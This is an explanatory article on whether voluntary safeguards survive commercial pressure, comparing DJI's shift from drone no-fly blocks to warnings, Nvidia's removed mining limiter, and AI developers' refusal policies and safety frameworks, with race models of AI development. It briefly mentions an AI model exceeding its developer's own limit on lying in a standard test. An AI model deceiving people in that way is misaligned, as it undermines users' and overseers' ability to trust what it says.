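# Do voluntary product safeguards last? Drone no-fly zones, Nvidia's mining limiter and AI refusals

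## What a voluntary safeguard is and the ways it can end

Companies sometimes limit what their products can do even though no law requires it. The drone maker DJI kept its aircraft out of airport airspace, the chip maker Nvidia slowed its graphics cards when owners used them to mine cryptocurrency, and AI developers train their models to decline certain requests. Because these limits are voluntary, the companies can also remove them.

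DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, did so in the United States on 13 January 2025. Until then, its drones could not take off inside zones it had marked as restricted, such as those around airports and government buildings. A drone that reached the edge of a zone slowed down and hovered there, according to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*. After the change, the pilot instead saw an alert in the flight app and could ignore it and fly on.

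DJI broke no law by removing its no-fly zones, and no change in the law prompted the removal. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, told Popular Science that it does not require manufacturers to use geofencing, software that uses a drone's position to keep it out of mapped areas. Pilots were already responsible for staying out of restricted airspace, and they still are. The FAA can fine an operator up to $75,000 per violation. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, summed up the company's position to Hollister of The Verge in *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying*: "You chose to do it. Therefore, you can choose to remove it."

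### The terms

A voluntary safeguard is a limit on a product's use that the vendor builds in or promises without a legal duty to do so. An example would be a rental firm making its electric scooters slow down in a crowded square when the city doesn't require it. A mandate is a legal duty on the vendor, with a penalty or loss of market access for breach. Seat belts are mandated, for example, because a carmaker cannot sell a car without them. US airspace rules bind pilots rather than vendors, so DJI's no-fly zones were voluntary even where the flights they stopped would have been illegal.

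A safeguard can be partly voluntary and partly required by law. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, describes an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework (a policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which precautions). The law largely leaves the contents to the company, so a developer must keep promises that it mostly chose to make.

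A hard block stops the action unless the vendor grants an exception, as when a bank declines a card abroad until the customer calls. A dismissable warning lets the user click it away and go ahead, like the page a web browser shows before an unsafe site. The two differ in who decides at the moment of use. DJI's staff decided under its block, because a person had to review every application to unlock a zone, whereas the pilot decides under the warning. For someone who has strayed toward an airport by mistake, the two may work about equally well. A determined intruder could get past even the block, and Welsh mentioned wrapping the drone's GPS in tin foil. The choice between them probably matters most for pilots who know about the zone but think a short flight will do no harm.

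Commercial pressure on a safeguard comes from its running cost, the customers it annoys, and the sales lost to rivals without it. Harris (2024), a former Facebook employee, gave the US Senate an example of lost business. In 2018 Facebook cut the number of viral videos in favour of posts from friends and family, and in his account TikTok filled the gap. Harris concluded that voluntary self-regulation "is a myth". One case is not enough to show that, and TikTok might well have grown anyway. But the mechanism is plausible, because a company that holds back does not reduce demand, and a rival can meet it.

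### Where a safeguard can sit

A limit can be placed anywhere from a product's circuits to a paragraph on the company's website. Its location largely determines who can change it, how quickly, and whether anyone outside the company will notice.

| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | How fast the change reaches users | How outsiders can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware (the physical parts) | The manufacturer, when it designs a new model | Only as people buy new units | By inspecting or testing the product |
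| Firmware (software stored on the device) | The manufacturer | When the owner installs an update | From release notes, or by testing |
| Driver (software through which a computer runs a component) | The manufacturer | When the owner installs a new version | From release notes, if they mention it; otherwise by testing |
| App | The developer | At the next update of the app or its data | Usually at once, on the screen |
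| Company server | The company's staff | Immediately, for everyone connected | Only from changed results |
| Trained model behaviour | The AI developer, by retraining or replacing the model | After training, then at once for users of the developer's own service | By putting the same requests to the model again and again |
| Written policy | The company's management | At once on paper, later in the product | By comparing published versions |

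A safeguard is most durable when it is built into hardware. When Nvidia began to slow mining on its gaming cards, it also launched a separate line of cards for miners. Wuebbling (2021) explained for the company in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that these had no display outputs. A download cannot add those outputs. But a limit that depends on the physical product cannot be applied to units already sold. Nvidia's limit on gaming cards began with a new model, and the company confirmed in PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* that older cards would still mine at full speed.

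A vendor can undo a layered safeguard by changing only the layer that is easiest to change. Nvidia's limiter on its gaming cards used a handshake between the chip, the card's firmware and the driver, the company's spokesman said, according to the hardware site Tom's Hardware. This was a reason to doubt that miners could get round the limiter just by swapping the software. But Nvidia accidentally released drivers without the limiter, and they had spread among miners by the time the company withdrew them, according to TechPowerUp, another hardware site.

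When owners can decline an update, a new restriction may not reach the people it is aimed at, but anyone who wants a restriction removed can install the update that removes it. In January 2015, after a drone crashed on the White House grounds, DJI issued an update that blocked flights over Washington. Fortune (2015) reported that most owners did not have to install it, though those who declined would miss later features. The 2025 change, which loosened restrictions, also needed the owner's consent, and DJI (2025) told pilots to connect the app to the internet and click "Update".

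A limit that depends on a company's servers and staff is also vulnerable because someone has to pay to run it every day, whereas a physical limit such as a missing socket costs nothing to maintain. DJI tried to process unlock requests within an hour, at any time of day, and Welsh told Hollister that the burden had been "growing exponentially".

AI refusals are harder to locate. A developer can train the model itself to decline or place a separate filter between the model and the user, and the two may look the same from outside. Both are meant to carry out a refusal policy, the developer's rules for which requests its model should decline. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the text is roughly zero to three months ahead of the models' actual behaviour, and acknowledges that training can lag behind the text or teach something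 that conflicts with it. A developer's policy and its model's behaviour can therefore each change without the other.

Outsiders can see the policy more easily than the behaviour, though following changes to the policy still takes some effort. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec in dated versions, such as the 27 October version (OpenAI, 2025). In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would no longer write a blog post for every update, so readers have to compare the versions themselves.

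Someone has to keep testing a model to detect changes in its behaviour. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system, described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, that regularly gives AI models Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, asks them to repeat it, and counts the refusals. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began to refuse substantially more text related to Israel, and in early September the newer GPT-5 began to refuse text on medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. Both changes increased refusals, so an unannounced change does not always loosen a safeguard. Encyclopedia articles are mild material, so these tests reveal little about how a model handles a request for help with a weapon. They also cannot show whether OpenAI changed the policy, the training or something else.

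### Five ways a safeguard ends

The clearest way a safeguard can end is formal withdrawal, in which the vendor states publicly that the limit no longer applies. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a new version of its frontier safety framework that dropped its core commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety thresholds. Senior people at the company explained the decision in public. The case is close to rewording because the framework kept its name, but it counts as withdrawal because the commitment was removed.

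When a company weakens a safeguard from a block to a warning, part of it remains. DJI objected to the idea that it had scrapped its geofencing system and correctly pointed out that the zones and alerts were still there, but the zones no longer stop anyone from flying into them.

In a silent removal, the company drops a safeguard without announcing it, and users find out for themselves. Nvidia removed the mining limiter in a driver released in October 2022 and didn't mention the change in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). An owner discovered it after running a mining test and seeing the speed jump.

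Rewording applies to promises, where the company keeps the document but edits it to cover less. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its frontier safety framework, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular use). Fortune (2025) reported that other specialists praised the same revision for its clearer risk categories. Rewording is the hardest ending to judge, because a single revision can strengthen some commitments while weakening others.

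A safeguard can also lapse because its purpose has gone. Nvidia's limiter targeted the mining of Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency. On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that does not use mining, which left the limiter with almost nothing to restrict.

These endings overlap. Nvidia's limiter lapsed and then disappeared silently, and DJI announced in a blog post that it was weakening its no-fly zones. The labels mostly describe how openly a vendor acted and how much of the limit it left in place. Only "lapse" also explains why the safeguard ended. A safeguard can also end in breach, when the company breaks its promise without withdrawing it. Gallagher reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a limit on how often a model it deploys may lie in a standard test, and a week later released a coding model that exceeded it. The company argued that the limit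 did not apply to coding models.

### When an ending is evidence of commercial pressure

Dropping a safeguard should count as choosing money over caution only if three conditions are met. The harm that the safeguard addressed must still have been possible when the vendor dropped it. The safeguard must still have been preventing some of that harm. And there must be signs, beyond the vendor's own account of its motives, that dropping it reduced costs, complaints or lost sales. If another explanation fits the timing just as well, the evidence is weak at best.

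Nvidia's limiter fails the first condition. By the time Nvidia removed it, mining had become unprofitable and few miners remained to buy cards, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) pointed out. That argument is more convincing than TechPowerUp's view that the removal was a "last-ditch effort" to clear unsold cards, presumably by making them attractive to miners again. The limiter also fails the second condition, because miners had long since found ways around most of it.

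DJI's change is a better candidate. Pilots still fly where they should not, and Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes Brendan Schulman, who used to run policy at DJI, as writing of "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed to safety. The zones also took staff time and irritated professional customers, though Welsh denied that saving money had been a focus. Moore's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* reports that some observers suspected retaliation against Washington, which the company denied, because the announcement came ten days after the US government took a step toward banning DJI's drones. The timing of the European change makes this less likely, because DJI had begun it a year earlier. The case is fair evidence about cost and annoyed customers but poor evidence about rivals. Welsh said that drivers would switch brands if a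 car restricted where they could go, but that was an analogy, not a report of lost sales.

Anthropic gave the opposite explanation. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, in remarks quoted by Gallagher, that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A company is unlikely to acknowledge commercial pressure more directly, but the explanation is also convenient, because blaming rivals looks better than merely changing one's mind. DJI had a similar interest in denying that money mattered. The third condition therefore requires evidence beyond the vendor's word.

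Even a long list of endings that pass the test would not show how often safeguards fail, because a limit that a company keeps for twenty years rarely gets news coverage.

### The cases and the questions

DJI introduced geofencing in 2013 and extended it after a drone crashed at the White House in January 2015. The company began replacing its flight blocks with warnings in Britain and parts of the European Union in January 2024, and in the United States a year later.

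Nvidia announced in February 2021 that its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, so that more cards would go to gamers. Nvidia removed the limiter in October 2022, about a month after Ethereum mining ended.

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024. In February 2025 it rewrote the document around "intellectual freedom", the principle that people should be able to explore any idea as long as the model does no significant harm. In the summer of 2025, Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic they tested.

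The same two questions apply to all three cases. Do safeguards last when no government mandates them? Where governments have mandated them, what have companies done that they were not already doing?

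## Why a company adopts a safeguard and when it pays to drop it

Companies adopt voluntary safeguards for several reasons, and any of those reasons can disappear while the safeguard is still running.

Companies often adopt a safeguard to head off regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that supporters of a new law bear the cost of organising and campaigning for it. To use invented figures, if a campaign would cost consumers 10 and the law would be worth 15 to them, they will campaign. If the companies voluntarily provide 6 of that benefit, a law would add only 9, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so consumers won't campaign. The companies then face a milder limit than the law would have set. In data on toxic chemical releases, Maxwell and colleagues found that firms cut their releases when the threat of regulation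 grew. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, which is indirect, since a firm surrounded by conservationists may also be trying to please its customers or staff.

The theory also depends on voluntary limits making people less likely to demand a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, in the American Political Science Review, reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A company that leaves such a programme may therefore bring back the threat of a law for its rivals as well. But if the threat recedes for another reason, such as a change of government, the companies are still spending money on protection they no longer need.

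Companies also adopt safeguards because they fear blame, which probably played a part when DJI extended its no-fly zones after the White House crash. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes had emerged in industries that citizens and government regarded as undisciplined, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. This motive weakens when the law puts the blame on someone else, such as the drone's pilot.

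A safeguard can also reassure buyers, as a child-proof cap reassures parents. That works until rivals advertise a similar safeguard that does less and buyers cannot tell the two apart.

Some limits have little to do with preventing harm. Nvidia's mining limiter kept its gaming and mining products separate. A limit like this serves no purpose once one of the two groups of buyers disappears, as the miners did.

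Sometimes a company adopts a safeguard because its founders or staff think it is right. The safeguard then depends on those people staying and keeping their influence. The company may also be acting out of self-interest. In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, firms profit from letting socially responsible employees correct social ills. Some of these firms lobby for bad rules because they gain from acting responsibly where the rules are poor.

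### A worked example with two companies

The numbers in this example are invented. Two companies sell similar products, and each earns 100 a year. A safeguard costs 5 to run. If only one company drops it, it takes 10 from its rival, because some customers prefer the unrestricted product. Each company that drops the safeguard also causes incidents and a public backlash that cost both companies 6 each.

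| | Company B keeps the safeguard | Company B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A keeps the safeguard** | A earns 95, B earns 95 | A earns 79, B earns 104 |
| **Company A drops it** | A earns 104, B earns 79 | A earns 88, B earns 88 |

If only A drops the safeguard, it earns 100 + 10 − 6 = 104, while B earns 100 − 5 − 10 − 6 = 79. If both drop it, each saves the 5 but pays the 6 twice, so each earns 88.

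A company earns 9 more by dropping the safeguard, whatever its rival does. Its earnings rise from 95 to 104 if the rival keeps the safeguard, and from 79 to 88 if the rival has dropped it. Yet each company earns more when both keep the safeguard (95) than when both drop it (88). Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The gain of 9 is the 5 saved, plus 10 from customers the company wins or stops losing, minus the 6 it pays for the harm. The company doesn't count the other 6, which its rival pays. The 10 only moves from one company to the other, so each decision to drop the safeguard saves the two companies together 5 and costs them 12.

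A promise between the companies does not change these figures, but a mandate with a large enough penalty does. The expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, must exceed 9. With a fine of 30, the regulator must catch more than 30% of violations. If it catches only 20%, the expected penalty is 6 and dropping the safeguard still pays. A mandate that works leaves each company with 95 instead of 88, so a company may sincerely want a law requiring a safeguard that it would not keep on its own.

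All this depends on the backlash hurting the companies. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that an entire industry often bears the cost of failing to regulate itself. Here that cost is the 6. If it were zero, all the harm would fall on outsiders, such as people living near a polluting factory. The two companies would then earn 100 each if both dropped the safeguard and 95 each if both kept it, so neither would want an industry pact to keep it. A company that dropped the safeguard alone would gain 15, so a fine of 30 would deter it only if the regulator caught more than half of violations.

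If the other numbers stay the same and the shared cost is below 2.5, neither company wants the safeguard. Between 2.5 and 15, both want it, but each has a reason to drop it. Above 15, the harm to a company's own earnings is large enough that it keeps the safeguard even if its rival does not.

Real companies make this choice more than once. Suppose they choose every year, and if one drops its safeguard, the other then drops its own for good. The first company gains 9 in the first year and loses 7 (95 minus 88) in every later year. Two years of retaliation more than cancel the gain, so a patient company would keep its safeguard. But the threat of retaliation works only if the rival notices the change. If the rival takes two years to notice, the first company has already gained 18. Such a delay is more likely with AI refusals than with no-fly zones, because a change in refusals is harder to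 see from outside.

### Races between AI developers

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and precautions slow them down. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e (enmity) is how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

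In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all n teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, it faces an extra chance ε of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop trimming when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that value exceeds 1.

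With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If two teams mind losing to each other only half as much, they choose full safety. In this model, teams can skimp on safety even though all of them would lose everything in a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can raise the risk of disaster. In the example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows the other's. But the teams choose only once, and *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that a one-off race leaves out how companies watch and respond to each other. In its own model, when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if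 and only if its rivals stop. An honest promise matters much more here than in the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that believes its rival will keep a promise wants to keep its own.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can continuously adjust how fast they develop capabilities while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is moderate, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and which one occurs depends on the firms' expectations. When it is high, the firms hold back even without a law. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm whose rival sees its new capabilities only after a delay can build a larger lead before the rival responds. This model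 seems to fit promises that companies make in public and renew every year better than the one-off race does, but it doesn't show whether the companies believe the risk is high enough to hold back.

A company may achieve little by holding back alone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three AI developers during a period when AI increasingly automates AI research. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three follow a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one developer follows the rule, its rivals slow down somewhat but not to its pace, and most of the benefit disappears.

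Gan also separates two causes of the race: competition for a commercial prize (the 10 in the invented example) and the harm that each developer causes to the others (the ignored 6). The prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk, or 44% if the starting risk is 25%. These percentages are illustrations, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and set the strength of competition so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. The finding that one developer's restraint achieves little is more useful than the figures, and it helps to explain why some AI developers' safety policies let them relax a precaution if a rival goes ahead without it.

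A joint promise does not solve the problem if it leaves out what the companies compete on. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race, although the audits could reduce risk in other ways.

### The chemical industry's promise

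The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was a real-world test of a shared promise without penalties. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the whole industry's reputation, and its American trade association launched the programme in 1989. Every member had to adopt six codes covering matters such as pollution and emergency planning. The codes did not specify how far a company had to cut its emissions, and each company assessed its own progress.

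In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) examined whether the programme reduced pollution. At that point the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox used the toxic-release reports that US plants must file, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, because the list ranges from phosgene, a chemical weapon, to food colouring. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and scored each plant by how far its emissions differed from that estimate.

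Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. This fits the suspicion that some joined to deflect criticism, although members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they advised caution about concluding that the programme had made members worse. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but only non-members sped up their improvement after the programme began.

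The programme did help protect companies' share prices from other firms' accidents. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) tracked share prices after 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one firm cut the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care the loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible. The firms that had the accidents lost about 1% on average over the whole period, so the invented example's assumption that a company's failure hurts its rival as much as itself is not far-fetched. Non-members gained as much protection as members, which gave firms a reason to stay out and let others pay for the programme.

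Together, the two studies suggest that a voluntary programme can weaken companies' motive to keep the promises they made under it. If a programme reassures the public without reducing the harm, the shared cost of 6 shrinks towards zero, and the gain from dropping a safeguard rises from 9 towards 15. King and Lenox saw the same danger in trade associations, which can protect their members by improving the industry's image instead of fixing the problem.

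The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 participating plants a year, a reduction of 69%. To separate the programme's effect from differences between firms that join and firms that don't, the study used pollution regulation, which pushes firms to join but should not itself affect accidents. Comparing members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates suggest that the programme reduced accidents, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

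The results for pollution and accidents can both be right, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. Even when nobody enforces its promises, a company has more reason to keep one about preventing explosions than one about cutting emissions.

The association made third-party certification compulsory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. This is evidence against relying on inspection alone, though it does not prove that certification was useless. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes effective programmes as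 combining impartial checks with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

The US nuclear industry had that combination. Its safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice reported its findings about a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research that judged the institute highly successful, but also note that nuclear operators were few and faced less competition. In the example's terms, the penalty was larger and the 10 was smaller, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

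### Where the example breaks down

A market leader may have no reason to drop a safeguard. If no rival can take its customers, the 10 in the example disappears, and dropping the safeguard saves 5 but costs 6. A very large company also suffers more when its industry's reputation is damaged. King and Lenox give the chemical maker Du Pont as an example of a firm with so much at stake in that reputation that joining Responsible Care pays even if others free-ride. DJI kept geofencing for years while its rivals largely did without it, but a company in that position can still drop a safeguard if the running cost rises. In the example, a rise from 5 to 7 is enough, because the saving then exceeds the cost of 6.

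Dropping a safeguard also pays less if buyers want it. If the company that drops it loses 10 in sales to its rival instead of gaining 10, it earns 84 instead of 95. Buyers are more likely to want a safeguard that protects them, such as a saw's blade guard, than one that protects strangers, such as a no-fly zone. A few safeguards pay for themselves, so companies need no rule or pact to adopt them. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, mentions the theory that pollution is a symptom of inefficient production, so that a firm can cut waste and costs together.

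Founders and staff may care about things other than earnings. In the example, keeping the safeguard has to be worth more than 9 a year to them to outweigh the gain from dropping it. If the rival drops its safeguard while they keep theirs, their company earns 79 and the rival earns 104, and they could lose investors or their jobs because of the gap.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how people behave under this kind of pressure. Players in the experiment competed in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

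The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option right after their opponent did, and they tended to take more risks when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. The effect of being behind was statistically significant in one version of their analysis but not in another, so the response to the opponent's last move is the firmer result. The players were also risking only their own winnings, and a founder who morally objects to dropping a safeguard may hold out longer than someone who merely dislikes gambling.

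## DJI's no-fly zones: how they worked and why they became warnings

For a decade DJI was roughly like the company in the invented example that keeps its safeguard while its rival has none. It began blocking flights near airports in 2013. At least one rival advertised that it did not block them, but DJI still extended its own block twice before dropping it.

### The first no-fly zones and GEO

DJI introduced its first system in 2013 and named it No Fly Zone. It kept the company's drones away from airports, even when the pilot had permission to be there. Heliguy's *DJI Announces GEO Geofencing System That You Can Override*, a drone dealer's blog post from 2015, complained that it had stopped commercial pilots who had already cleared their flights with air traffic control. (Heliguy dates the zones to 2014, but DJI itself gives 2013.)

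After the White House crash in January 2015, DJI released an update that blocked its drones from flying in Washington and put no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports, Fortune reported. A DJI spokesman said the company was releasing it "a bit earlier" to encourage responsible flying, so the crash seems to have hastened the expansion rather than caused it.

That November, DJI (2015) announced a replacement called Geospatial Environment Online (GEO). GEO covered more kinds of places, including prisons and power plants, and included live information about temporary closures around forest fires, stadium events and VIP visits. But it let users unlock many of the zones themselves. Brendan Schulman, then DJI's head of policy, said experience had shown that in most instances "strict geofencing is the wrong approach". DJI had promised GEO for December but ran a public test first, and the full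 version reached its flight app in July 2016, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *DJI GO App Now Includes GEO Geofencing System* (2016).

Drone makers faced the threat of a law requiring geofencing. In the summer of 2015, drones had flown close to airliners at New York's Kennedy Airport three days in a row, and Senator Chuck Schumer had introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in America. The bill stalled. Leswing (2015), in *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*, quoted Kevin Pomfret, a drone lawyer, as saying that the industry's move might hold off "draconian legislation". DJI openly opposed a mandate, arguing that it had come across operators with permission to fly in virtually every place that seemed a good candidate for a geofence.

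### How GEO worked

DJI built GEO's map with airspace data from AirMap, a Californian start-up. Sorting locations into zones required some judgement. For example, US guidance for hobbyists mentioned flying near "an airport", and DJI had to decide whether that included heliports, seaplane bases and private airstrips. DJI's *Airport GEO Zones* explains that the company decided to exclude them and gave such places a warning at most. DJI closed everything within 15 miles of Washington. Between 15 and 30 miles out, users could unlock the zone themselves, partly because the area contained long-established model aircraft clubs and many buildings where someone might fly a drone indoors.

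DJI later redrew its airport zones in GEO 2.0, replacing simple distances such as a five-mile radius. The new zones followed Annex 14, the airport standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The strictest zones became long and thin, because aircraft are lowest along the line of the runway. At an airport with a 3 km runway, the area closed to all drone flight was a rectangle 9 km long and 1.2 km wide. Height limits continued beyond it, to about 15 km from the end of the runway.

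| Zone | Where it lay at an airport | What the drone did | What the pilot had to do to fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Along the runway and 3 km past each end | Would not take off inside; stopped at the edge | Apply to DJI for an unlock |
| Altitude | In widening strips beyond the Restricted Zone | Flew, but no higher than 60 or 150 metres | Stay below the limit |
| Authorization | In an oval around the runway, with a 4 km semicircle at each end | Would not take off until unlocked | Unlock it with a verified account |
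| Enhanced Warning | In a 2 km ring outside the oval | Flew after a prompt | Press "Confirm" |
| Warning | In controlled airspace further out | Flew | Nothing |

The software checked the drone's position against the map before take-off. DroneDeploy, which makes drone-mapping software, tells customers in *No Fly Zones / Restricted Areas* that DJI's code would stop the take-off even when they were using DroneDeploy's app.

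Once a drone had stopped at the boundary, the pilot could not push it forward with the control sticks, according to DJI's *Unlock Flyzone Sample*, a guide for app developers. If a drone got inside a Restricted Zone, it landed automatically. The pilot could steer it sideways as it came down but could not stop the descent, according to Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. Some owners bypassed the system entirely, so the block mainly affected people who used the drone as DJI had sold it.

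Temporary zones were less reliable than permanent ones, because a drone received them only if its owner connected to the internet before the flight. Welsh told Hollister that a hard block over a wildfire could therefore stop firefighters without stopping onlookers. Over the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, DJI set up a zone that pilots could unlock themselves.

To unlock an Authorization Zone, the user needed an account verified with a payment card or a mobile phone number. DJI did not check whether the user had permission to fly there, and told users that this was their responsibility. But if someone unlocked a zone and the authorities later investigated, DJI's verification partner could supply the card or phone number behind the account, along with the place and time.

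Flying in a Restricted Zone required an application to DJI. Pilot Institute, an online school for drone pilots, breaks the process into seven steps. The applicant registered an account, authenticated it, gave contact details, added the drone, added the pilot, submitted the request and, once DJI had approved it, downloaded the approval to the drone. The approval had no effect until it was downloaded, which could be a problem for a crew already in the field.

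### Was it only ever educational?

Three days after announcing the change in the United States, DJI answered its critics in a second post, writing that GEO had "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool".

DJI had used similar language from the start. In 2015 it said it had designed GEO mainly for newcomers flying for fun, and it called the system "advisory only" in answer to a question about whether DJI was telling users what the aviation rules were. The phrase meant that the map was not an official statement of the law. But in the same announcement DJI said that by default the drone would not fly into or take off in places that raised safety or security concerns.

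The claim is true of the warning zones and roughly true of Authorization Zones, where users had to stop and identify themselves but then decided for themselves whether to fly. It is false of Restricted Zones, where the drone stopped the pilot, even if he may well have learned something about airspace in the process. DJI conceded this in the same post when it wrote that the change "gives back control to operators".

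DJI may have meant only that it was not a police force, which is fair. It fined nobody, and it said it would not hand over users' details without a specific reason. But the critics were objecting to the loss of the block on flights.

### How DJI withdrew the block

DJI took about two years to make the change worldwide. It began in January 2024 with Britain and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany. DJI said it had started with European countries whose official maps of restricted airspace met the technical standards. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June 2024. The remaining EU countries were due to get the update in January 2025, and it took effect in the United States on the 13th of that month. DJI said it had planned to release the American update months earlier but had delayed it to make sure it worked properly.

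On 17 November 2025, DJI (2025) began extending the change to "all remaining international markets worldwide", starting with consumer and enterprise drones. Agricultural drones were to follow from December. DJI named no exceptions, although "international" may exclude China, its home market. It also announced that it would retire its service for unlock requests in early 2026, which makes the decision harder to reverse. DJI could restore a block with a software update, but without people to review requests, the block would shut out even pilots who had permission to fly, as the 2013 system did.

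Restricted Zones everywhere became Enhanced Warning Zones, a category DJI already used. DJI had once described it as covering concerns that were "not primarily safety-related", such as wildlife protection areas, though it had also used it for the outermost ring at airports. The change extended the category to runways. In the United States, a pilot who accepts the new warning acknowledges that crewed aircraft may be flying very low or landing nearby, according to DroneXL (2025), a drone news site. The pilot must still get permission from the FAA separately.

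### DJI's reasons

DJI's main argument was that aviation law holds the operator responsible. Welsh compared a drone to a Cessna, a small private plane, which also doesn't restrict where its pilot can fly. But Cessna pilots have to qualify first, and this weakens the comparison. Welsh told Hollister that DJI had created geofencing because anyone could buy a drone in a shop and be flying it 30 minutes later. The principle was also not new in 2024. DJI had told users in 2015 that they were responsible for checking the rules, and it still blocked flights for eight more years.

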